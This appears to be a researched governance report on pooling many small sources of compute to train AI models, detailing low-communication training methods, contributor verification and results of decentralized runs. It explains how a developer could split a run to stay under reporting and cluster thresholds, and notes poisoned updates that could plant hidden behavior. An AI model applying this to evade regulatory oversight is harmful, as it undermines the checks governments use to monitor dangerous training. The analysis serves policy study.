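# Pooling small sources of compute, data and expertise into a dangerous AI capability

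## What does it mean to pool small sources into a dangerous capability?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, pooling means joining many small sources of computing power, data or skill to build or run an AI system that none of them could produce alone. This matters to regulators because most rules and treaty proposals for advanced AI apply to large things, such as an enormous training run, a building full of specialized chips, or a cloud customer with an unusually big order. A small source falls outside such a rule, and a thousand of them may too, even when they all work on one model.

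Some bank customers have long split large transfers into small ones, each under the sum that a bank must report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a comparison with AI, where a developer could divide one training run among several cloud providers so that no single share reaches the reporting level. Policy researchers call this compute structuring.

How much pooling it takes to produce a dangerous capability depends partly on how "dangerous" is defined. The definition in Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, covered models that help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, uses a wider definition that includes models that could substantially speed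 up the building of a catastrophic system, and models that somebody could modify to do so. Under the wider definition, a group of small contributors has to achieve less to produce a dangerous model.

### What training and inference use up

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how each chip processes a batch of data, adjusts the weights slightly to fit it better, sends the adjustment to all the other chips, and starts again. Training requires fast chips, nearby memory to hold the weights, links between the chips, a lot of data, and people who know how to set up the run and repair it when it fails.

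Inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, needs far less hardware than training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work) to train, while a few GPUs can run a copy of it. But the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that requests from a popular service's hundreds of millions of users can together use more computing than the training did.

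The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s).

Chips vary, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses 8-bit operations instead in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these a second, so a developer who can train at the lower precision gets about twice as many operations from the same hardware. H100-equivalents also ignore memory and the links between chips. Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), another MIRI paper, put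 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents, but those chips have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference hardware that takes memory and communication between chips into account.

To get from chips to training compute, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, multiply four quantities:

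training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and utilization is typically 20% to 60% when training language models. Large training runs usually last two to four months.

One treaty proposal, also from MIRI, would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so this is roughly enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the point above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would take about 183 times as much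 compute, or 50 years on the same 16 chips. In theory, 183 such clusters working in parallel, with some 2,900 chips in total, would reach it in 100 days.

### Why governments count operations

Governments would prefer to measure a model's danger directly, but they can't test a model before it exists, and the results of later tests depend heavily on who runs them and how. Training compute can be measured earlier, and it tracks performance. A model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers increase compute, parameters and data together. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws.

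*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives further reasons for using training compute as a measure. A developer can estimate the figure while still planning the run, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold applies to a handful of rich companies but not to university groups. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

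Pooling changes where the chips are, but a pooled run uses at least as much compute as a run in one building, and usually more. Heim and Koessler's other argument, that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker and so less worrying model, therefore doesn't apply to pooling. If a law sets a training threshold (an amount of training compute above which duties or a ban apply), a pooled run can cross it just as a centralized one does, but the regulator may lose the means of finding out. Many proposals therefore add a cluster threshold, an amount of hardware in one place or network above which the owner must register or report it. Small sites can stay under this second threshold.

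Compute is a rough proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and capability as an imperfect guide to the harm that follows. The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it for lack of a better measure, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

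Most of these exceptions reduce how much anyone would have to pool. Some specialized models are risky even though they are small. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Executive Order 14110 accordingly set its compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than its general one. Post-training, meaning work on a model after the main training run, can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Erben and colleagues say that the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened as developers have put more compute into reasoning at the time of use.

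Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. This range is too wide to say much about timing, but even at the slowest rate, the number of groups of chips needed would fall from 183 to 18 well within the time that most legislation stays in force.

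### Distributed and decentralized training

Writers on this subject often use "distributed" and "decentralized" as if they meant the same thing. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose to separate them. Engineers once called any training on several chips distributed, but every frontier model now needs many chips, so the old sense no longer picks anything out. In the newer sense, distributed training takes place at several distant sites under one coordinating organization. Decentralized training uses hardware that a community of contributors provides, without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues arrange the possibilities by the number of parties and the number of sites:

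| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralized: no example | Decentralized: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and outside contributors) |

The empty cell would hold a project whose members put their chips in one building. A regulator could find that building as easily as any other large data center, so this case adds little to the problem of pooling.

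Distributed training can take place entirely at large sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and companies usually do this because no single location can supply enough electricity. Such a company's sites are easy to notice. Distributed training becomes a problem for regulators when one organization uses many sites that are each too small to register.

Decentralization is a matter of degree. A network may accept chips from strangers and still rely on one server to combine their work, or on one company to assign tasks and monitor the machines. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had yet fully eliminated central control. The looser definition, "little or no central control", fits real projects better. This report uses "pooled run" for both distributed and decentralized training.

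### When small sources add up

The figure of 183 groups is based on the assumption that their work simply adds together. This is nearly true for some tasks, most clearly inference. A machine that can hold a whole copy of a model can answer requests without communicating with other machines, so twice as many machines give about twice as many answers. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, comes close to this. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favor the successful ones. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which takes up to 1,000 passes through the model for each pass that changes it, according to Kryś and colleagues. Scattered machines can do that part and send back only the attempts and their scores.

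Pooling compute for the main training run wastes some of it, because copies of a model that learn separately drift apart, and combining them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one node to eight loses a factor of 1.5 in compute (a node is one self-contained unit of hardware, from a home computer to a rack of servers). If each further eightfold increase loses the same factor, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a central run to train an equally good model. By the same rule, the 183 groups would lose a factor of about 2.8, so their 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a central run.

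That is a rough guess, because the experiments behind such estimates used at most 16 copies, as Rahman notes, and the loss seems to shrink as models grow. Rahman also deducts compute when limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model than the compute could support. The result is quality-adjusted compute, the amount of well-used compute in a single data center that would give an equally good model. This figure is a better guide to danger than the raw total, but a law based on the number of operations would apply to the raw total.

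Sometimes small sources do not add up because one missing requirement, such as memory, blocks the rest. In the simplest methods of pooling compute, every node must hold the whole model, so a thousand machines that are each too small for it contribute nothing until someone finds a way to split the model among them. Combining weak models does not make a strong one either. Erben and colleagues consider ensembles, in which software sends each question to whichever of several models handles it best. They judge that an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members do, and they would not add the members' training compute together. So 10²⁵ FLOP spent on one model is very different from 10²⁵ FLOP spread over 183 unconnected models.

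Compute, data and expertise therefore need separate answers. Compute is the easiest of the three to pool, though pooled compute is less effective than the same amount in one place. Pooling data helps only where the contributions differ, because a model learns little from a second copy of the same web page. Under scaling laws, the amount of data needed also grows with compute. The largest runs that Rahman models would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web, so a project could gather plenty of chips and still run short of text.

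Expertise is harder to add up than compute or data. Barnett observes that few researchers can push the frontier forward, and a hundred beginners cannot replace one of them. But once somebody publishes a method as working code, it is open to everyone, and a project that only repeats what others have done may need no frontier researcher. AI systems that carry out research themselves would further reduce the need for scarce experts.

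### Who would do the pooling

Three kinds of actor come up in discussions of pooling, and findings about one of them carry over poorly to the others.

A well-funded developer or a state might pool hardware to avoid a rule. In the case Rahman models, an organization with ample money buys its own chips, places them at many sites below the cluster threshold, and trains for up to two years while inspectors look for it. It can choose uniform hardware and trust its own machines. Staying secret is harder, because the longer the operation runs and the more people it employs, the more likely somebody is to talk.

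An open network of volunteers or paid contributors has almost the opposite difficulties. It recruits in public and may be breaking no law, but it has to attract enough hardware, cope with machines that come and go, and check that strangers contribute honestly. If it ever became fully decentralized, no one person or company could switch it off. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million, with the stated aim of letting communities build models that rival those of the large companies.

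Someone might also use stolen or hijacked machines, or other people's cloud accounts. The thief then pays little for the chips but has an unstable supply, because the hardware is whatever the victims own and the thief loses access when they notice. This is a crime whatever the size of the training run, so the police and the victims have grounds to act long before the run reaches any compute threshold.

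## How can machines joined only by the internet train one model?

Machines in different places can train one model if they keep exchanging updates to it, but the main obstacle is the amount of data they must exchange. In the standard method, data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

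Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million tokens, which took about 235,000 steps. At each step, a node has to send 671 billion numbers and receive as many back, or 43 trillion bits in total at 32 bits per number. A typical household can upload 60 megabits a second, so one step would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest trainable model would have about 600 million parameters.

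That calculation has the nodes synchronize after every step and send every number in full. Training can succeed without either.

### Synchronizing less often

The simplest change is to let each replica take many training steps alone before the nodes average their weights. This is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. The steps between synchronizations are called inner steps, and H is the number of them. With H = 500, the nodes exchange data 500 times less often, which cuts the 5,000 years of transmission to ten.

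The idea goes back at least to 1993, and researchers have reinvented it several times under different names, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). One version, federated averaging, trains on data that must stay on users' devices. But in most of this work, the machines synchronized at least every 20 steps, which is too often for slow connections.

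Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, raised the number to 500 for language models. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses two optimizers (an optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights). Within each replica, an inner optimizer called AdamW, the usual choice for language models, takes the H steps. Replica r then computes its pseudo-gradient:

Δᵣ = θ_old − θᵣ

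Here θ_old stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and θᵣ for the replica's weights after its H steps. The nodes average the pseudo-gradients of all the replicas to get Δ, and an outer optimizer applies the result to the shared model:

m ← βm + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α(Δ + βm)

The quantity m is momentum, a fading record of earlier rounds. The constant β sets how slowly it fades, and α sets the size of the outer step. With β at zero and α at one, the formula reduces to plain averaging of the replicas' weights. Momentum moves the shared model further in directions on which successive rounds agree. In a later test on a model with 512 million parameters, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. Loss is the model's average prediction error, and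 differences of a few hundredths matter.

The main DiLoCo experiment trained eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model, synchronizing them every 500 steps. The final model reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run with the same data and compute. Giving each replica a different kind of text made little difference to the result. But the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters, and most runs started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. Starting from random weights instead raised perplexity by about 0.1.

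How often the nodes must synchronize depends on the set-up. Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was just 2.9% higher when nodes synchronized every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), with eight single-GPU workers, results got much worse as the interval rose from 100 steps to 500 and then 1,000. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the replicas drift apart as they train, so the average of their separate changes becomes a poorer approximation of what synchronized training would have produced. Charles and colleagues found that larger models lose less from long intervals, which helps anyone pooling machines for a big run.

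### Training without waiting

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the nodes still have to move the whole model at once when they synchronize, and their chips stand idle until it arrives. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the nodes exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the peak load on the connection is half as large.

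The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives, each node blends it with its own, slightly newer copy. Finally, the nodes send pseudo-gradients as 4-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, then add them up at full precision.

Douillard and colleagues tested the combination on a one-billion-parameter model, using two replicas and 25 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.66 while exchanging 1.1 terabytes of data, compared with a loss of 2.67 and 441 terabytes for ordinary data parallelism. They estimate that the ordinary run would take 109 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link, and the streaming run less than one hour.

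In Epoch AI's example, going from 32 bits to 4 would cut the remaining ten years of transmission to about 15 months, some of which would overlap with training. That is still slow. In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed a link of 1 to 5 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. A small data center can buy such a link, but a typical home has only about 60 megabits a second.

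In both versions of DiLoCo, all the replicas move in lockstep, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. A Google team removed this constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its system has independent "learners", each a group of chips with its own replica, and a central program, the syncer, that runs on ordinary processors. A learner never stops to wait for the others. The syncer collects a fragment as soon as a minimum number of learners (the quorum) have reported, updates the shared copy, and sends it out. Offline learners miss that round and catch up later.

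Learners that run at different speeds contribute different amounts of work, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Both counts reset to zero whenever the learner receives an update. A learner that has processed more text gets more weight. If two learners have processed the same amount, the one that took fewer steps, and so used larger and less noisy batches, gets more weight.

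A quorum of one keeps every chip busy, but by itself it makes the model worse. On a mixture of two chip generations, the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 with a quorum of all eight learners to 25.7 with a quorum of one. Adding a short grace period, in which the syncer uses spare time to collect more fragments before it acts, brought the score back up to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

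The team then simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. A data-parallel system that could drop its broken parts and continue managed 58%, and one without that ability managed 27%. A model with 5 billion parameters had about the same test scores whether it was trained with separate learners or with the data-parallel method. The real experiments used thousands of chips, all belonging to one company. Machines also come and go in a volunteer network. Google tested learners that joined partway through a run, but not home connections or dishonest participants. When the number of learners doubled for part of a run, training with the same total compute took 25% less time, whereas data-parallel training got no faster.

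### Sending only the largest changes

Another way to reduce traffic is to send only the most important values in each pseudo-gradient. Douillard and colleagues tried this for Streaming DiLoCo and found that setting values to zero hurt the model, while rounding them did not. Sarfi and colleagues, at the company Covenant AI and several Canadian universities, found a version that works, called SparseLoCo.

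Each node keeps a record, eᵣ, of the changes it has not yet sent. After H inner steps, it adds its new pseudo-gradient to this record, sends the largest entries, and keeps the rest for later:

sᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(sᵣ))

eᵣ ← sᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

θ_new = θ_old − α × (average of Δ̂ᵣ over all replicas)

Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block of the model and drops the others. Q rounds each surviving value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The leftovers go into eᵣ, a record engineers call error feedback, where a small change that keeps recurring accumulates until it is large enough to send. The constant β, usually 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly.

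The record also serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both accumulate past changes. When Sarfi and colleagues kept the momentum and added Top-k, results got much worse. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent, until these dominate the updates. Sending the largest values also worked better than sending a random selection. When they sent 3.12% of the values, the loss was 2.70 with the largest and 2.98 with a random selection.

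Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the method to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, and report that it compresses each update more than 146-fold. They divide the weights into blocks of 4,096 and send 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2¹² = 4,096. One block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, more than 146 times as much. A more efficient encoding could cut each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found it not worth the extra computation.

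For the 671-billion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example, one update would shrink from 2.7 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes. A 60 Mbps connection could upload it in 41 minutes instead of four days. Downloading takes longer because every node needs every other node's update. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronization took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 Mbps. But by their own compression figure, each update would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. Their contributors may have had faster connections than the paper states.

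Strong compression can also lower quality. In the tests on the 512-million-parameter model, with eight replicas and 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 when it sent 3.12% of the values, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for fully synchronized training. With 50 inner steps, SparseLoCo did worse than DiLoCo (2.89 against 2.81) when it sent only 64 values out of 4,096, or 1.56%, and it did best when it sent 12.5% or more.

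Epoch AI estimated what these savings could make possible, starting from INTELLECT-1, a pooled run that used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large, which would need about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training would allow roughly another fourfold increase, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. This limit accounts only for bandwidth. Someone would still have to find the chips, and Epoch AI warns that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or in combination.

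### Splitting a model that no node can hold

In all of these methods, every node holds the whole model, and training takes much more memory than the weights alone. The AdamW optimizer stores two more numbers for each parameter. Douillard and colleagues calculate that training a 100-billion-parameter model with AdamW takes 1,117 gigabytes, the memory of 14 H100s. Each contributor to Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is far fewer than a frontier data center has, but the requirement excludes nearly everyone with a home computer.

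To include small machines, a project has to divide the model itself. Data centers often split individual layers among chips, but this requires links approaching a terabyte a second, according to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). Pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds a few consecutive layers (a stage), is better suited to the internet. The node processes a piece of text, passes the intermediate results (activations) to a node holding the next stage, and later receives gradients back along the same route.

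The activations are large, so sending them over the internet is slow. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives an example from Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, the activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them to the next node takes 5 seconds at 100 Mbps, and a forward pass through all the layers takes nearly 3 minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of these passes.

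Larger models ease this problem. Doubling a layer's width doubles the activations it has to send but quadruples the arithmetic, or about that, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) calls this the square-cube law of distributed training and reports that some larger models can train at full efficiency over connections of a few hundred Mbps.

Pluralis also compresses the activations. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) constrain the model's weights so that the activations stay within a small set of directions that every node knows. A node sends only the coordinates along those directions, and the next node reconstructs the rest. This makes the activations up to 100 times smaller to send, cutting the 5 seconds in Snewin's example to as little as 0.05. With connections as slow as 80 Mbps, models with billions of parameters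 learned as well per step as they did in a data center with 100-gigabit links.

Several nodes hold the same stage, so they also have to average their gradients. Pluralis approximates each large table of gradients as the product of two thin ones, which reduces the data for one layer from 800 megabytes to 12.5. In its public run, on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, nodes often dropped out and left the averaging incomplete. In some rounds, a node reached only 10% of its peers. The engineers let training continue with partial averages. Every five steps, the nodes also averaged a sample of their weights, to limit how far copies of the same stage could diverge. A scheduling program sends more work to fast machines and reroutes it when a machine disappears. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), decentralized training with a pipeline is "now well established".

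Mixture-of-experts models allow another way to divide the work. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI describes two projects, learning@home and SPES, that place different experts on different nodes. Each node then needs enough memory for its own experts, however large the whole model becomes.

### Pooling attempts in reinforcement learning

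Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone. A program then scores the attempts at each problem relative to one another, and a smaller group of machines updates the model's weights.

The weights must then return to every machine that generates attempts, which could mean long waits after each adjustment. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep working with an older version, often two to five steps behind, while the new one downloads. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. If all the attempts at a problem score the same, they give no information about what to change, so the system discards them. The scattered machines therefore had to generate more attempts for each adjustment,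 and they did four times as much computing as the training machines.

Memory is still a limit. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, which is too much for most home graphics cards unless several machines share the model. Prime Intellect has used a pipeline to split a model across machines in another project. The method also needs a capable model to start from. If a group starts with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and pools only the reinforcement learning, it can skip the main training run, which is the hardest part to pool.

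### Checking work from strangers

An organization that owns all its nodes can assume that they run as instructed, but this assumption is unsafe in an open network, especially one that pays for contributions. A participant may send random numbers to save on computing, copy somebody else's update, register the same machine several times, or try to ruin the model. Repeating everyone's work to check it would take as much computing as the training itself.

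Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a cheaper system, Gauntlet, which tests whether an update improves the model. A participant called a validator measures the model's loss L on a random sample of text D, applies a scaled-down version of participant p's update, and measures the loss again:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

Here β is a small step size. A positive score means the update reduced the model's errors. The validator doesn't need to check how the participant produced the update, so participants are free to improve on the standard method, for example by processing more data than the program specifies.

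Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few participants in each (five in the first run). It therefore ranks them against one another and builds up their ratings over time, as chess rating systems do.

An update copied from someone else would also pass the loss test. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant specific text to train on in every round. An update trained on that text should reduce the loss more on it than on text chosen at random, and the validator keeps a running record of whether each participant's updates do. Over time, the record rises above zero for an honest participant but stays near zero for a copier, because the copied update came from training on different text. The final score is the rating multiplied by this record.

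Quicker tests, which cover many more participants, check whether an update arrived on time and in the right format. They also compare a few of the participant's weights with the validator's own to see whether the two models still match. Only the best-scoring updates, 15 per round in the first run, go into the shared model. Payment rises with the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score, so someone with ten GPUs earns more by combining them into one strong participant than by registering ten weak ones.

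A single extremely large update could wreck the model before its sender's rating fell, so in the first run Gauntlet scaled all updates to the same size before averaging them. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behavior that its tests do not measure. For example, an update that improved predictions on ordinary text while planting hidden behavior could pass. The system also remained partly centralized, because the validator with the most money at stake chose which updates to include and supplied the official copy of the model.

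### How much compute pooling wastes

Noise, like drift between replicas, is one reason pooling wastes compute. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simple regression problem, several workers add more noise than one when the total batch size is the same.

Charles and colleagues measured the effect with 30 inner steps and up to eight replicas, tuning the settings separately for each model size. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism.

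| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two replicas it disappears. Charles and colleagues also trained a 10-billion-parameter model with four replicas, and its loss was 0.29% higher, about the same increase as at 2.4 billion parameters. The penalty may be leveling off, although they predicted the settings for this model instead of tuning them.

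Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.5-fold loss of compute comes from the results for eight replicas. Its figure of a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes is an extrapolation at a constant factor, which Epoch AI calls naive, and it depends heavily on the starting model. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a model's prediction error (its "loss") is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Compute grows with the square of N, because larger models also train on more text. The smallest model's 3.9% penalty is therefore equivalent to a 2.2-fold loss of compute, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model's 1.1% penalty to a 1.25-fold loss. Extrapolated to 10,000 nodes in the same way, the compute loss is 35-fold for the smallest model and less than threefold for the larger one.

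Experiments with more replicas give mixed support to the assumption of a constant factor. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo on 8, 16 and 32 replicas, with 50 inner steps. The losses were 2.81, 2.87 and 2.93, so each doubling added 0.06. But synchronized training reached 2.69, so the penalty for eight replicas was more than 4%, over twice what Charles and colleagues found at a similar size with more frequent synchronization. In *LACCO* (2026), a model with 134 million parameters had losses of 2.941, 2.961, 3.029 and 3.143 on 2, 4, 8 and 16 replicas. Each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before, though the experiment kept most other settings fixed instead of tuning them for each number of replicas. If the same happened in large models, sixfold would be too low for 10,000 nodes.

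Better methods and larger models can narrow the gap with synchronized training. With 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for synchronized training. A project could also reduce the number of replicas by splitting the model into a pipeline of 32 stages, so that 10,000 machines would form only about 310 complete copies. The machines running the same stage could average their gradients at every step, as Pluralis does, to avoid the drift from long intervals of separate training. This would require more communication and expose the project to the failures that Pluralis encountered when nodes dropped out.

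## What have pooled training runs achieved so far?

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the largest training run to date on hardware from outside contributors. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and produced a language model about as good as a leading open model from 2023.

A huge model trained on very little text can do very little, so the parameter counts that projects often announce are not enough to judge a model's capability. The table therefore includes training compute, calculated at six operations per parameter per token except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it.

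| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes of eight H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Nodes of approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 contributors on average, each with at least eight B200s |
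| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus 44 of the company's own |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home and rented GPUs |

### The first runs

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines connected over the internet. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 8.3 minutes to synchronize, so they spent about 82% of their time computing. The model was weak even for its size. When Lidin and colleagues compared several pooled models with Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects on which random guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B,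 which has fewer parameters but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests. Its MMLU score was 24.2%, no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the project's first run, while the project was still under way. Its training text also differed from INTELLECT-1's, so the low scores may have little to do with pooling. They still show that compute predicts ability only loosely when the data and training methods vary.

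Both projects accepted only participants whom the organizers had approved.

### Covenant-72B

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", separate projects with their own tasks and rewards, and the company Covenant AI operated the one that trained the model. Each round, the Gauntlet scoring system selected updates from at most 20 contributors for the shared model. On average, 24.4 contributors sent updates per round and 16.9 were selected. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

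The team measured 70 seconds of synchronization after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, although well below their peak speed. Based on the published batch sizes, each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute stretch, about a quarter of the theoretical maximum for eight B200s. At that pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days without interruptions.

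Fewer contributors took part than the training schedule assumed, so the team extended the schedule by 13,500 steps. When progress began to stall late in the run, they cut the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360 K2. When Covenant-72B appeared, LLaMA-2-70B, released in July 2023, was nearly three years old, and LLM360 K2, released in 2024, was nearly two.

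| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
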